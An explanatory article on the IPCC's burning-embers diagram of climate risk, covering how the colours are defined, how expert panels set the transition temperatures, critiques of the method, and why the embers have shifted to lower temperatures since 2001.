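# The IPCC's burning-embers diagram, and whether a chart like it could show AI risk to policymakers

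## What is a burning-embers diagram, and how do you read one?

A burning-embers diagram is a chart of how the risks of climate change grow as the world warms. Each vertical bar shows one class of risk against a temperature scale, and its colour changes from white at the bottom through yellow and red to purple as the temperature rises. The glowing colours gave the diagram its nickname, and each bar is called an ember. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, first published such a diagram in 2001 and has revised it several times since. The temperature scale is based on measurement, but the colours reflect a group of experts' judgment of how serious the harm is at each temperature. The design isn't specific to climate, and policymakers might want a similar chart for risk from artificial intelligence (AI).

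### The IPCC and the word "dangerous"

Since 1988 the IPCC has reviewed the published research on the causes and effects of climate change and on possible responses (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025, *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*). Scientists write its reports. The most recent full set is the Sixth Assessment Report (2021–2023). According to the IPCC, that report's 2022 volume on impacts has 18 chapters and is the work of "hundreds of experts". The current diagram is in the chapter *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, by O’Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, which had three coordinating lead authors (from the United States, the Netherlands and Malaysia), eleven lead authors and more than a hundred contributors.

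That one chapter fills 128 pages, and few ministers will read it. Each volume therefore opens with a short summary for policymakers, with references to the chapters that support its findings. Scientists draft the summary and governments approve it line by line, by consensus, so a chart that appears there has the backing of both.

The diagram exists because of the word "dangerous" in a treaty. Article 2 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted by governments in 1992, sets the objective of holding greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means caused by humans). The article names no temperature. To choose one, negotiators needed to know what tends to happen at one degree of warming, or two, or four. That evidence was scattered across a very large literature in many disciplines,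 so they turned to a body of scientists.

Scientists could only partly settle what counts as "dangerous" climate change. *Burning Embers*, a 2020 review of the diagram's history by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, notes that projections are uncertain, that impacts differ by region and sector, and that what people understand by "dangerous" depends on their values. In the IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*, O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues include the glossary they gave to the experts who set the current colours. It states that the definition of dangerous interference "cannot be based on scientific arguments alone".

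### Five reasons for concern

The IPCC first attempted an overview in a chapter of its Third Assessment Report (2001). The chapter concluded that no single measure, such as lost income, could cover everything that might matter to a policymaker. Early drafts had three classes of risk and the final text had five, called reasons for concern. The IPCC has kept the same five since.

- Threatened systems are natural or human systems that exist only within narrow ranges. Warm-water coral reefs are the standard example.
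- Extreme weather covers events such as the Russian heatwave of 2010.
- Unequal impacts concern who bears the harm. Studies project that climate change will put between 8 and 80 million more people at risk of hunger by 2050, and nearly 80% of them live in Africa and Asia.
- Total global impacts are harms that one can add up across the world, in money, lives or species. Models project, for instance, that the mass of animals in the ocean will fall by about 5% for each degree of warming.
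- Large one-off events are abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

These classes overlap, so it would be a mistake to add the embers together. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, count the decline of coral reefs under threatened systems and also treat the possible loss of reefs worldwide as a large one-off event.

The 2001 diagram in the summary for policymakers already had upright bars beside a temperature graph, but used only white, yellow and red. The chapter printed a version in shades of grey, with one row for each reason for concern. According to Zommers and colleagues, the authors chose colours like those of a traffic light but left out green because it might have suggested safety. The diagram measured warming from 1990, when the world had already warmed by about 0.6 °C. The Fifth Assessment Report (2014) added purple and linked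 white and yellow to the detection of actual impacts.

### The scale, the colours and the confidence marks

The scale on the current diagram shows the rise in average global surface temperature since 1850–1900, a period that stands in for the pre-industrial climate. O'Neill and colleagues report that the decade 2011–2020 was 1.09 °C warmer than that period, with an uncertainty range of 0.95 to 1.20 °C. A dashed line across the diagram marks 1.09 °C. The colours below the line show impacts that have already happened, and those above it show projections.

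The scale contains no dates. Two degrees of warming could arrive in the 2050s, the 2080s or 2100, depending mostly on emissions, and the ember is the same in each case. For timing, a reader has to look at the graph of possible temperature paths that the IPCC prints beside the embers. Average warming for 2081–2100 is very likely to be between 1.0 and 1.8 °C under the lowest-emission scenario and between 3.3 and 5.7 °C under the highest.

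The four colours stand for four risk levels, and the 2022 chapter defines each of them.

White means undetectable: "No associated impacts are detectable and attributable to climate change." An impact is detectable when researchers can tell it apart from ordinary variation, and attributable when they can trace it to climate change rather than another cause. White reflects the available evidence, so some harm may exist that nobody has yet been able to show.

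Yellow means moderate risk, where impacts are "both detectable and attributable to climate change with at least ...". The rating also depends on the size, likelihood and timing of the harm, and on the ability of people or nature to respond.

Red means high: "severe and widespread impacts" that the authors judge to be high on one or more of those criteria.

Purple means very high risk. It requires a very high risk of severe impacts, together with "significant irreversibility or the persistence of climate-related hazards" and a limited ability to adapt. A large harm that people could undo or adapt to does not meet the definition.

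The colour shades gradually from one risk level to the next. IPCC authors define each transition by three temperatures: where it begins, where it ends, and a best estimate in between, where the colour is an even mix of the two. They consider the true transition equally likely to lie above or below the best estimate, which need not be at the midpoint of the band. Because warming is only an approximate guide to when impacts occur, the diagram shows no sharp threshold at, say, 1.5 °C.

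One to four dots beside each transition show the authors' confidence in it, from low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and the agreement about it. A transition to purple marks the same level of risk whether confidence is low or high. Confidence also depends on how wide a band the authors draw. For extreme weather, they put the upper end of the move from yellow to red at 1.5 °C with high confidence, and noted that they would have put it at 1.3 °C with medium confidence.

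The table gives the temperatures that O’Neill and colleagues list for all five embers, in degrees above 1850–1900, with the best estimate in brackets.

| Ember (IPCC's name) | White to yellow | Yellow to red | Red to purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened systems (unique and threatened systems) | 0.4–0.7 (0.5), very high confidence | 0.7–1.2 (0.9), very high | 1.2–2.0 (1.5), high |
| Extreme weather (extreme weather events) | 0.5–0.7 (0.5), very high | 1.0–1.5 (1.2), high | 1.8–2.5 (2.0), medium |
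| Unequal impacts (distribution of impacts) | 0.7–1.0 (0.8), high | 1.5–2.0 (1.8), medium | 2.0–3.5 (3.0), medium |
| Total global impacts (global aggregate impacts) | 1.0–1.5 (1.3), medium | 1.5–2.5 (2.0), medium | 2.5–4.5 (2.7–3.7), medium |
| Large one-off events (large-scale singular events) | 0.7–1.0 (0.9), high | 1.5–2.5 (2.0), medium | 2.5–4.0 (none), low |

### One ember from bottom to top

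The ember for threatened systems changes colour earliest. It is white from zero to 0.4 °C, and the yellow starts there because researchers first detected climate impacts on coral reefs in the 1980s, when warming was at about that level. The transition to yellow is complete at 0.7 °C, roughly the warming of the 1990s, by which time there was also evidence of change in mountaintop ecosystems and in species that depend on sea ice. The authors have very high confidence in this transition, but they claim only that climate change had by then demonstrably harmed some systems of this kind, not most of them.

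The transition to red begins at 0.7 °C, reaches its midpoint at 0.9 °C and is complete at 1.2 °C, again with very high confidence. The dashed line for 2011–2020 crosses the upper part of this transition. The evidence comes mostly from observation. Half the coral on shallow reefs across the northern and central two-thirds of the Great Barrier Reef died in 2015 and 2016, and the number of new corals settling there in 2018 was 11% of the long-term average. Scientists have also attributed the first extinctions to climate change, including that of the Bramble Cay melomys. O'Neill and colleagues claim that "a substantial number" of threatened systems are at high risk at this level, so others may not be.

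The transition to purple starts at 1.2 °C, which was treated as the present-day level at the time of writing and is a little above the average for the decade. The best estimate for the transition is 1.5 °C, and above 2.0 °C the ember is purple throughout. The evidence for this transition is largely projection, and confidence is one step lower, at high. An earlier IPCC report projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C. In one study of about 34,000 insect species, 6% would lose more than half of their climatically suitable range at 1.5 °C and 18% would at 2 °C. Between 1.5 and 2 °C, the Arctic Ocean would be practically free of ice in September in some years.

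All of this assumes low to no adaptation, meaning that people go on making scattered, local adjustments to what they already do. Assuming more adaptation would make only a limited difference to the purple for threatened systems, because a larger network of nature reserves does little for a submerged island or a mountain species with no higher ground to move to. The chapter acknowledges that extensive protection could help in theory, but judges it infeasible at the necessary scale. The assumption matters more for extreme weather, where early-warning systems and flood defences save lives. The chapter cites one study in which the point of high risk for heat deaths moves from 1.5 to 1.8 °C in a scenario with more adaptation.

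Reading an ember downwards can also mislead. If the world passed 2 °C and then cooled to 1 °C, the colour at 1 °C would not describe its condition, because cooling would not bring back extinct species or dead reefs. The diagram excludes such an overshoot for lack of studies. It also excludes harm from responses to climate change, such as energy crops that take land from food. The same colour in two embers means that both risks meet the same definition, not that the harms are equal in size.

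### What is measured and what is judged

The diagram's temperature scale is based on thermometer measurements. It has some uncertainty, because scientists revise old records and because models and observations handle ocean temperature differently, but this uncertainty is small. Marbaix and colleagues put the correction to measured warming between the 2014 and 2021–2023 reports at about 0.08 °C. Over the same period, some of the transitions on the embers moved by roughly 1 °C.

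Experts judge the temperature at which an ember turns from yellow to red, since no instrument can measure it. The caption of the IPCC's *Figure SPM.4*, the 2023 version of the diagram, attributes the embers to "a literature based expert elicitation". A panel of the report's own authors read the evidence, gave their temperatures separately and then agreed on common ones. Observations constrain their judgments most at the bottom of an ember, where they decide whether an impact has been detected and traced to its cause. Higher up, they have to decide which impacts count as severe and widespread, and the definitions give no number for either word.

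The embers are the best-known example of what can be called a judged-colour chart, which has a measured scale and colours that experts set by judgement. The role of judgement is easiest to see where the experts could not agree on a figure or declined to give one. For the move to purple in total global impacts, their best estimate was a range, 2.7 to 3.7 °C, and the ember uses the midpoint, 3.2 °C. For large one-off events, they gave no best estimate. *Reasons for concern*, an explainer from the Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather service, attributes the low confidence there to uncertain projections of sea level at higher warming. The printed diagram still shows that transition as a smooth passage from red to purple, and only a single dot marks the difference.

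## How do the authors decide where the colours change?

The first diagram appeared in a 2001 chapter written by a team of physical, biological and social scientists. They read the published studies of climate impacts and debated them at meetings until they agreed where each ember should change colour. They also responded to comments from expert and government reviewers. Zommers and colleagues write that the team neither worked systematically nor documented the process. The chapter mostly gave risks for four ranges of temperature: the warming already observed, less than 2 °C above 1990, 2 to 3 °C, and more than 3 °C. The colour changes are therefore not precise to a tenth of a degree.

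The team chose average global temperature as the scale because researchers could relate it both to many impact studies and to the concentration of greenhouse gases. But a scale without dates can't show the speed of warming, which matters because people and ecosystems can adapt more easily to slow warming than to fast.

Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the matching chapter of the Fourth Assessment Report (2007) had worked on the 2001 chapter. The 2007 group set out criteria for a serious risk, the forerunners of those in today's definitions of the colours, and revised the 2001 judgements in prose. They defended the new judgements as robust because three rounds of IPCC review had vetted them. Review can catch claims that the literature doesn't support, but reviewers who see only the agreed result can't tell how much the authors disagreed beforehand.

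### Sorting 102 risks

For the 2014 report, the chapter's authors first placed the colour transitions based on their own reading of the literature. Meanwhile, authors throughout the volume named 102 "key risks" in their fields, meaning risks that could become severe and that people have limited ability to adapt to. The chapter's authors sorted these into eight groups, matched the groups to the five reasons for concern, and then confirmed or changed their first placements.

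This gave the embers a much wider base of evidence and made it possible to trace which risks each ember was based on. It didn't supply a rule for turning a list of risks into a temperature, so the authors still did that by consensus.

They also began to rate their confidence in each transition. They had high confidence in the move from white to yellow for threatened systems and for extreme weather, partly because researchers had by then published many studies tracing observed impacts to climate change. Their confidence was medium for large one-off events, because it was uncertain how soon the ice sheets would lose their ice. According to Marbaix and colleagues, confidence marks first appeared on the diagram itself in a 2017 journal article.

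The IPCC began publishing the temperatures of each colour transition in its 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming. For earlier diagrams, researchers have had to measure the temperatures from the printed figure, which Marbaix and colleagues estimate introduces an error of about 0.1 °C.

### The land report's panel

The first fully documented procedure came with the 2019 special report *Climate Change and Land*. Its embers cover specific risks such as soil erosion, wildfire and water scarcity in dry regions, and were judged by eight of the report's authors from different chapters, regions and disciplines. Before giving any temperatures, the team fixed the research question, the rules for choosing experts, the reading material, and how answers would be collected and analysed. Hurlbert, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Risk management and decision-making in relation to sustainable development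 Supplementary Material*, describe these steps and list the literature that the panel used. Fixing the analysis in advance stops a team from choosing, after seeing the answers, the method that gives the neatest result.

The team first went through more than 300 journal articles and entered each in a shared database, which fills more than sixty pages in print. Each row records what the study measured and where, which climate scenario and period it covered, whether researchers had already detected the impact, how large the impact would be at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4.5 °C, and how much adaptation might help. For example, one study found that rice yields fell by 10% for each degree of extra night-time warmth, so its row lists losses of 10% at 1 °C, 20% at 2 °C and so on.

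Few rows are as complete as that. Many have no entry under any temperature, because the study reported only that yields would fall or that a crop disease would spread. The conversions are sometimes doubtful. One row cites a finding that maize and soybean yields drop by 6% for each day above 30 °C, then lists a loss of 6% per hot day at 1 °C of warming, 12% at 2 °C and 18% at 3 °C. The finding doesn't imply this, because warming brings more hot days, which is different from making each one twice as harmful. This is one row among hundreds, and we can't know whether it affected anyone's judgement. We can see it only because the team published the table, and there is nothing comparable to check for 2001.

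The experts then agreed on what each risk level meant in numbers. A risk counted as moderate, for example, if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land. These thresholds are much more precise than "severe and widespread", but they help only when a study reports people or hectares, and much of the database uses other measures, such as crop yields, food prices and the iron content of grain.

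The judging took three rounds. In the first, each expert worked alone, giving a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the temperature for every transition of every ember, with written reasons. The organisers removed the names, plotted the answers to show the spread, and sent the plots to all eight experts. In the second round, the experts could change their numbers, usually after going back to the studies on a transition where their answer had differed from the others. In the third, they met with a facilitator, whose job was to make sure the group considered every view supported by evidence. One expert presented an ember, explained where they would put the transitions and cited the literature, and the group talked until it reached consensus.

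Zommers and colleagues published the intermediate results for one ember, the stability of the food supply. For the moves from white to yellow and from red to purple, the spread of answers narrowed between the two anonymous rounds. For the move from yellow to red it hardly changed. After the discussion the panel settled on these bands:

- white to yellow at 0.75–0.85 °C, with high confidence
- yellow to red at 0.9–1.4 °C, with medium confidence
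- red to purple at 1.5–2.5 °C, with medium confidence

It is mildly reassuring that the answers for one transition didn't converge after the panel members saw each other's numbers. If answers always converged, one would suspect that people were simply conforming. But convergence alone doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, since eight people who read the same database can make the same mistake.

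The definition of purple requires that the ability to adapt be limited, but the experts had been using different ideas of what counts as adaptation and where its limits lie. When the group met and settled this, their ranges for purple narrowed. Working out how to weigh very different kinds of study against each other, such as economic models and records of observed damage, also helped them agree.

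### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Five experts judge where one ember turns from yellow to red, and each gives a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound in degrees of warming.

| Expert | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 | 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 |
| B | 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 |
| C | 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 | 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 |
| D | 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 | 1.4, 1.7, 2.3 |
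| E | 0.8, 1.2, 2.0 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.9 |
| Median | 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 | 1.1, 1.4, 1.9 |

In round one, D's best estimate of 2.4 °C is far above everyone else's. D can see this on the plot, which doesn't show who gave the other answers. D goes back to the literature and realises that the studies behind the 2.4 °C all assume farmers will switch to new crops, which the panel had agreed not to assume. D lowers the estimate to 1.7 °C, which is still the highest. E, who had relied on a single study for an estimate of 0.8 °C, raises it to 1.0 °C. A moves up slightly, and B and C change nothing.

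The best estimates ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 °C in the first round but only from 1.3 to 1.7 °C in the second, while the medians barely moved. The second round also produced an explanation of the remaining disagreement.

The group then meets. It starts from the median band of 1.1 to 1.9 °C, and D argues that two good studies find only scattered harm below 2 °C. The others accept this for the top of the band. The panel settles on 1.1 to 2.0 °C, keeps 1.4 °C as its best estimate, and rates its confidence as medium. On the diagram the ember begins to redden at 1.1 °C, is an even mix of yellow and red at 1.4 °C and is fully red at 2.0 °C. (The land panel plotted probability curves fitted to the answers, where this example uses medians to keep the arithmetic short.)

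### Why a narrower band costs confidence

The narrower a band is, the more likely it is that part of the true transition lies outside it.

With the same evidence, the invented panel can narrow its band only by lowering its confidence. A band from 1.0 to 2.3 °C would contain the whole round-two range of all five experts. They could hold it with high confidence, but a minister would learn little from it. A band from 1.1 to 2.0 °C contains the ranges of A, B and C but cuts off a little of D's and E's. A band from 1.3 to 1.7 °C contains all five best estimates but nobody's full range, so each expert would have to call it too narrow.

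Zommers and colleagues report that the land panel discussed how to balance narrow transitions against confidence. Narrow transitions are more useful for policy, so the experts looked for the narrowest band in which they had reasonable confidence. The 2022 panel on the five reasons for concern made a similar choice for extreme weather, preferring a higher upper end for the transition because it could have high confidence in it.

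The trade-off between width and confidence applies to one transition and a fixed body of evidence, so wide bands on the finished diagram aren't necessarily the more certain ones. In the land report, the panel put the move from white to yellow for food stability in a band only 0.1 °C wide, with high confidence. It put the move from yellow to red for soil erosion in a band 1.5 °C wide, from 2.0 to 3.5 °C, but with low confidence because the evidence was poorer. Confidence also tends to fall towards the top of an ember. Across the land report's ten embers of this type, the panel had high confidence in seven of the moves from white to yellow and in only one of the moves from red to purple.

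The width of a band reflects both how unsure the experts are about where the change happens and how gradually they think the harm builds up, so a reader can't tell the two apart. The confidence dots help a little, but they rate the evidence for the band as drawn and don't separate the two.

### Delphi, SHELF and Cooke's method

The land panel's procedure combined two established methods of expert elicitation, Delphi and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). Both are standard in fields that need estimates before data are available. The regulator Food Standards Australia New Zealand (2024) lists Delphi, SHELF and a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke as perhaps the best-known protocols, in a report on how much illness from ten pathogens to attribute to each kind of food. The European Union's food safety agency trains its staff in the same three methods (Sahlin et al., 2024,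 *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). The table follows the comparison by Zommers and colleagues, which covers each method in its usual form.

| | Delphi | SHELF | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in probability beforehand | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private individual answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several rounds of individual answers | Yes | No | No |
| Experts talk to each other | No | Yes | No |
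| How the answers become one | Statistics on the final round | Pooled answers, which the group then discusses to consensus | An average weighted by each expert's score on test questions |

In Delphi, experts answer anonymously, so a famous name carries no extra weight, but they can't question each other's reasoning. SHELF normally brings six to ten people together with a trained facilitator. They discuss a pooled estimate and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from everything they have said. The land report combined Delphi's anonymous rounds with SHELF's discussion, and its panel of eight experts was within the usual size for SHELF.

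In Cooke's method, experts answer some questions for which the organisers already have the data. The organisers score each expert on accuracy and on how informative the answers are, then give those who do well more weight on the questions the study is meant to answer.

Suppose that in the invented panel, D earned a weight of 0.5 on the test questions, B 0.3, C 0.2 and the others zero. Averaging the round-one best estimates with those weights gives about 1.9 °C, compared with about 1.6 °C if everyone counts equally. This is only a sketch, because Cooke's method combines whole probability distributions. D was an outlier who moved back towards the group in the anonymous rounds, but D's high weight under Cooke's method suggests that D's first estimate may have deserved more attention from the group.

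No IPCC team seems to have built embers this way, and it would be difficult in practice because test questions need known answers. There is no known answer to when a risk becomes "high", because part of the question is what to call high. A panel could still test its members on the measurable parts, such as how much coral died in a given heatwave, and hope that skill on those questions carries over to judging risk levels.

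Reviews of these methods haven't found one that is best in general, and all of them are prone to known errors in how people estimate. One is anchoring, where someone's first answer pulls the later ones towards it, even if names are removed. For example, an expert who has just put the start of yellow at 0.8 °C may place red by stepping up from there instead of looking afresh at the evidence for red.

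### The ocean report's scores

A second team made embers for the 2019 special report *The Ocean and Cryosphere in a Changing Climate* (the cryosphere is the frozen part of the Earth), using a quite different method. Its scale was sea-level rise by 2100, at 43, 84 and 110 cm above the average for 1986–2005. The embers covered four kinds of low-lying coast: rich cities, towns on atolls, large farming deltas in the tropics, and Arctic communities. Eight people made the judgements, two for each kind of coast, without anonymous rounds.

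They broke the risk into nine parts and scored each one. Five parts increase the risk: the density of people and buildings, the loss of natural buffers such as reefs, flooding, erosion, and salt in the groundwater. The other four are responses: building sea walls, restoring ecosystems, moving people away, and stopping the land from sinking. The online version of the supplement (IPCC, 2022) lists every score. For today's risk, each harmful part gets up to 6 points, and responses take points off. For each of the three steps in sea level, the team could add up to 3 more points to each part. The five harmful parts can therefore score at most 30 points today and another 45 over the three steps, for a maximum of 75.

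The total score sets the colour. Only a total of zero counts as undetectable, and the colour then changes about every nine or ten points. For example, a total of 10 to 18 is moderate and 47 to 56 is very high. The team added a purple-black level above that, "extremely high", because some totals went beyond what "very high" was meant to cover.

Urban atolls score 18 today, which is moderate. Flooding adds 5 points because high tides already flood large parts of some of the islands. Sea walls subtract only 2 points because, although the massive defences of Male', the capital of the Maldives, scored 4 on their own, South Tarawa in Kiribati has mostly poor, handmade ones. With 84 cm of sea-level rise, the atolls score 41, between high and very high.

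The team drew each coast twice at each sea level, once with weak adaptation and once with strong. Weak means roughly what people do now. Strong means everything that is technically possible, with minimal financial, social and political obstacles. At 84 cm, strong adaptation lowers the total for the atolls from 41 to 34, which is still high, and the total for rich cities from 22 to 7, about where they are today. Strong adaptation is an upper limit on what people could do, so the lower ember is not a forecast.

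The scores make it easy to see why one coast is redder than another, and anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and add up again. Readers can't do that with the land panel's bands, which came out of a conversation. But the scoring still depends on judgement, both in the individual scores and in the decision to add them without weights, so that a point for salty groundwater counts as much as a point for flooding. Salinisation scores zero in the rich cities, and while it does, none of them can get beyond 60 points, while "extremely high" starts at 66. The even spacing of the colours is also a choice. A coast turns red when it has enough points, whether or not anyone would call the harm severe and widespread. Zommers and colleagues, who include two of the team's own members, accept that the link between the scores and actual risk still needs validation.

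### What the 2021–2023 chapters kept

The Sixth Assessment Report mostly followed the land report. Marbaix and colleagues describe a protocol in which the members of a group judged the temperatures individually over several rounds, then shared their answers and discussed them. They call the method "semi-standardized", and the chapters applied it with some variation. Their description doesn't include the sum of nine scores used for the coastal embers, but the IPCC reprinted those embers in the 2023 synthesis report, with the same two levels of response.

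Almost 90% of all the embers the IPCC has made date from the cycle that began with the 2018 special report and ended in 2023. They include the first embers for whole continents, but there are none for Asia or South America because only about half of the regional chapters included any.

The later chapters only partly adopted the ocean report's idea of judging the same risk under more than one level of adaptation. Marbaix and colleagues count 29 risks with at least two levels, a little over a quarter of those assessed. The chapter on Europe did it most directly. It rated individual measures as low, medium or high in effectiveness, again over several rounds, and then judged how far combinations of them would lower the risk.

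Others used a shortcut based on the land report, which had separate embers for two social futures. In one, population growth is low and governments work well; in the other, economic growth is slow and inequality is high. The land panel judged that the risk to food security reaches purple between 2.0 and 2.7 °C in the unequal future and doesn't reach it by 3 °C in the better one. Later authors often treated the better future as a case of high adaptation. Marbaix and colleagues point out that this is a simplification. The better future also has fewer people exposed to the risk, so some of the difference between the two embers isn't due to adaptation. There is still no agreed definition of "high" adaptation, so two embers with that label in different chapters may not mean the same thing.

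### The critics and the replies

In *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016), Oppenheimer, Little and Cooke criticised how the IPCC used expert judgement in general. Zommers and colleagues quote their description of it as "application dependent, controversial and implemented differently across chapters and reports". Cooke had developed the performance-weighted method, so he had an alternative to offer. Oppenheimer was an IPCC insider who, three years later, was a coordinating lead author of the ocean report's chapter on sea level and one of the eight people who scored its embers. Other critics wanted to see the full range of the experts' judgements, including the disagreements, and more use of numerical models.

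For the embers up to 2014, the criticism is hard to dispute. Zommers and colleagues concede that early teams didn't explain how they placed the transitions, and that this made people doubt whether another team would get the same result. They argue that the 2019 reports were better. Anonymous answers, written reasons, a common database and repeated rounds "may have reduced" the influence of dominant individuals and first guesses, and the ocean team published its scores. The hedge is appropriate, because their review doesn't describe the obvious test, which would be to give the land report's database to a second panel and compare the bands. Many of the review's authors had also built the embers it discusses.

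The panels were small, and their members came from the teams already writing the reports. The land team had written criteria for choosing experts, but all eight it chose were report authors. Zommers and colleagues agree that both 2019 panels needed more diverse members, and cite research in which mixed groups made better judgements than uniform ones, which are prone to groupthink and overconfidence. They suggest a moderator who is neither an author of the chapter nor a member of the panel. A larger panel of outsiders would be harder to arrange, because IPCC drafts are confidential, the authors are spread across time zones, and there is little money or meeting time. Report authors also have the advantage of having read the literature, and a well-known outsider who has not may do worse.

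The gaps in the records are harder to excuse, because they persist in the newest reports. Marbaix and colleagues collected every ember since 2001 in a database and found that the chapters differ widely in how much they explain. Some authors give reasons for each transition, while others discuss the risks separately from the embers and leave the reader to guess how they connect. In some cases the reasons exist only in notes from the elicitation, which may not have been kept. The researchers left one ember from 2018 out of their analysis because its information was incomplete, and another because the data for one of its transitions looked inconsistent. In the authors' defence, they add that when a group reaches a figure by consensus, its members may have agreed on it for different reasons, so there is no single explanation to write down.

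Both groups of researchers make much the same proposal, which is to record the experts' reasons on a standard form as they give them and publish them with the numbers. Zommers and colleagues would also publish the protocol beforehand, keep the same thresholds from one report to the next, and combine the two 2019 methods, so that experts score the drivers of a risk separately, revise their scores over several anonymous rounds, and only then meet. These changes would still not meet the critics' request to see the disagreements. The printed ember shows only the band that the panel agreed on, so a reader of the food-stability ember would not learn that the experts' answers on the move to red were almost as far apart after the second round as after the first.

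## Why have the colours moved to lower temperatures since 2001?

IPCC authors judged the five reasons for concern in 2001, 2007, 2014, 2018 and 2022, and in most cases each panel put the same level of risk at a lower temperature than the last. In 2001, three of the five embers showed at most moderate risk at 2 °C of warming. By 2022, all five were at least halfway from yellow to red at that temperature. Scientists may have learned that climate change does more harm than they thought, but the colours may also have changed meaning, or later panels may have had more worried members.

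### How far each ember moved

The 2007 chapter gave its new judgements in words only, after a dispute over the diagram. In 2009 Smith, Schneider and colleagues drew the revised embers beside those of 2001 in *Assessing dangerous climate change*. They give the 2001 temperatures as degrees above 1990, so the table adds 0.6 °C to put them on today's scale. It shows the move from yellow to red, with the midpoint first and the range in brackets. The 2001 figures are rough because that panel worked in steps of about a degree.

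| Ember | 2001 (°C) | 2022 (°C) | Fall in midpoint (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened systems | about 2.1 (1.6–2.6) | 0.9 (0.7–1.2) | 1.2 |
| Extreme weather | about 2.1 (1.6–2.6) | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 0.9 |
| Unequal impacts | about 3.1 (2.6–3.6) | 1.8 (1.5–2.0) | 1.3 |
| Total global impacts | about 3.1 (2.6–3.6) | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | 1.1 |
| Large one-off events | about 5.5 | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | 3.5 |

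Comparing the printed diagrams without adjusting for their different starting years understates each fall in temperature by 0.6 °C, which is half of the fall for threatened systems.

Four embers fell by roughly a degree, and the ember for large one-off events fell by about three times as much. Much of the movement came early. Zommers and colleagues cite a calculation by their co-author, the ecologist Andreas Fischlin, that the average midpoint dropped from 2.85 °C in 2001 to 1.5 °C in the 2007 assessment. They don't say whether he counted from 1990 or from pre-industrial times. The average for 2022 is about 1.6 °C above pre-industrial, so the embers have hardly moved on average since 2007 if he counted from pre-industrial times, but have come down by another half a degree if he counted from 1990.

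The colours moved unevenly between 2001 and 2022. In the 2009 drawing, the ember for threatened systems began to redden just above 0.6 °C and was red by about 1.6 °C. Zommers and colleagues describe the transitions to yellow and to red for threatened systems and for unequal impacts as relatively stable across several reports, presumably those after 2001. The colours for extreme weather moved to slightly higher temperatures in 2014.

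### New evidence

Large one-off events are the best test of whether new evidence moved the colours, because the relevant findings are easy to identify. The 2001 report showed substantial risk of such events only once warming passed 4 or 5 °C above 1990. The 2014 chapter cited evidence from the last interglacial, the warm period before the most recent ice age, as the main reason for changing the ember since 2007. The ice sheets shrank in that period even though the world was no more than 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, which makes a threshold of 5.5 °C above pre-industrial hard to defend.

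The interglacial evidence did not show how fast the ice would be lost, and the 2014 authors thought people could adapt to the rising sea if the loss took about a thousand years. By 2018, new observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already in the early stages of an instability in which the retreat of ice resting on the sea bed causes further retreat. The 2018 authors also considered the slowing of the Atlantic overturning circulation, El Niño, and the Southern Ocean's role in the carbon cycle. They put the midpoint of the transition to red below 2 °C.

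The 2022 panel then moved part of this ember back up, raising the start of the transition to high risk from 1.0 °C in 2018 to 1.5 °C. The notes to *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts* (2023) attribute this change "most probably", and at least in part, to the assessment of ice-sheet risks. The change is some evidence that the panels don't automatically make the diagram redder each time.

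The colours for extreme weather moved to lower temperatures after 2001 partly because of evidence about how vulnerable people are. The 2003 heatwave in Europe killed tens of thousands, and researchers concluded that greenhouse gases had made such an event much more likely. The heatwave and Hurricane Katrina also showed that rich countries coped worse with extremes than experts had assumed. Smith and colleagues lowered the temperature at which yellow turns to red, in some cases because extreme events had become more likely, and in others because a given amount of warming did more damage than was thought in 2001. Better preparation would make people less vulnerable, so it could in principle move the colours back to higher temperatures.

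For threatened systems, the 2007 report estimated, with only medium confidence, that 20–30% of known plant and animal species would probably face a higher risk of extinction if warming passed 1.5 to 2.5 °C above the 1980–1999 level. The 2001 report had no comparable estimate.

New evidence can also leave a colour where it was. Between 2007 and 2014, researchers learned more about the long-term damage that warming and ocean acidification together do to corals, but this mainly made the authors more confident in a judgement they had already reached.

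Zommers and colleagues think that advances in science and a broader literature explain most of the differences between reports. They cite the 2014 chapter for this, which itself made some of the changes, and say that a full account of the causes was beyond their review. The explanation is convincing for large one-off events, where the reasoning from finding to threshold is easy to follow, but it is harder to check for the other embers.

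### Changed definitions

In 2001 each ember had its own labels. For unequal impacts, yellow meant that some regions would lose and others gain, and red meant that most regions would lose. The 2009 diagram kept most of these labels but changed those for large one-off events from "very low" and "higher" to "low" and "high". The 2014 diagram used the same colour definitions for every ember, with red meaning "severe and widespread" impacts. Harm can be severe and widespread when fewer than half of all regions lose, so the newer definition might turn the ember for unequal impacts red at a lower temperature even without new evidence. No one seems to have measured this effect.

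The 2014 definitions also changed the boundary between white and yellow. White had meant little or no impact, but now it meant no impact that researchers could detect and trace to climate change. If flood damage in a region had grown, and researchers suspected climate change but couldn't yet show it, the damage could have been yellow on the 2001 chart but had to be white on the 2014 one.

Zommers and colleagues think this rule probably helped to move the extreme weather ember to a higher temperature in 2014. They also mention clearer criteria for judging risk and finer temperature steps. The rule can't explain the general move to lower temperatures, because it worked in the opposite direction. It also affects only the start of an ember, not the move from yellow to red.

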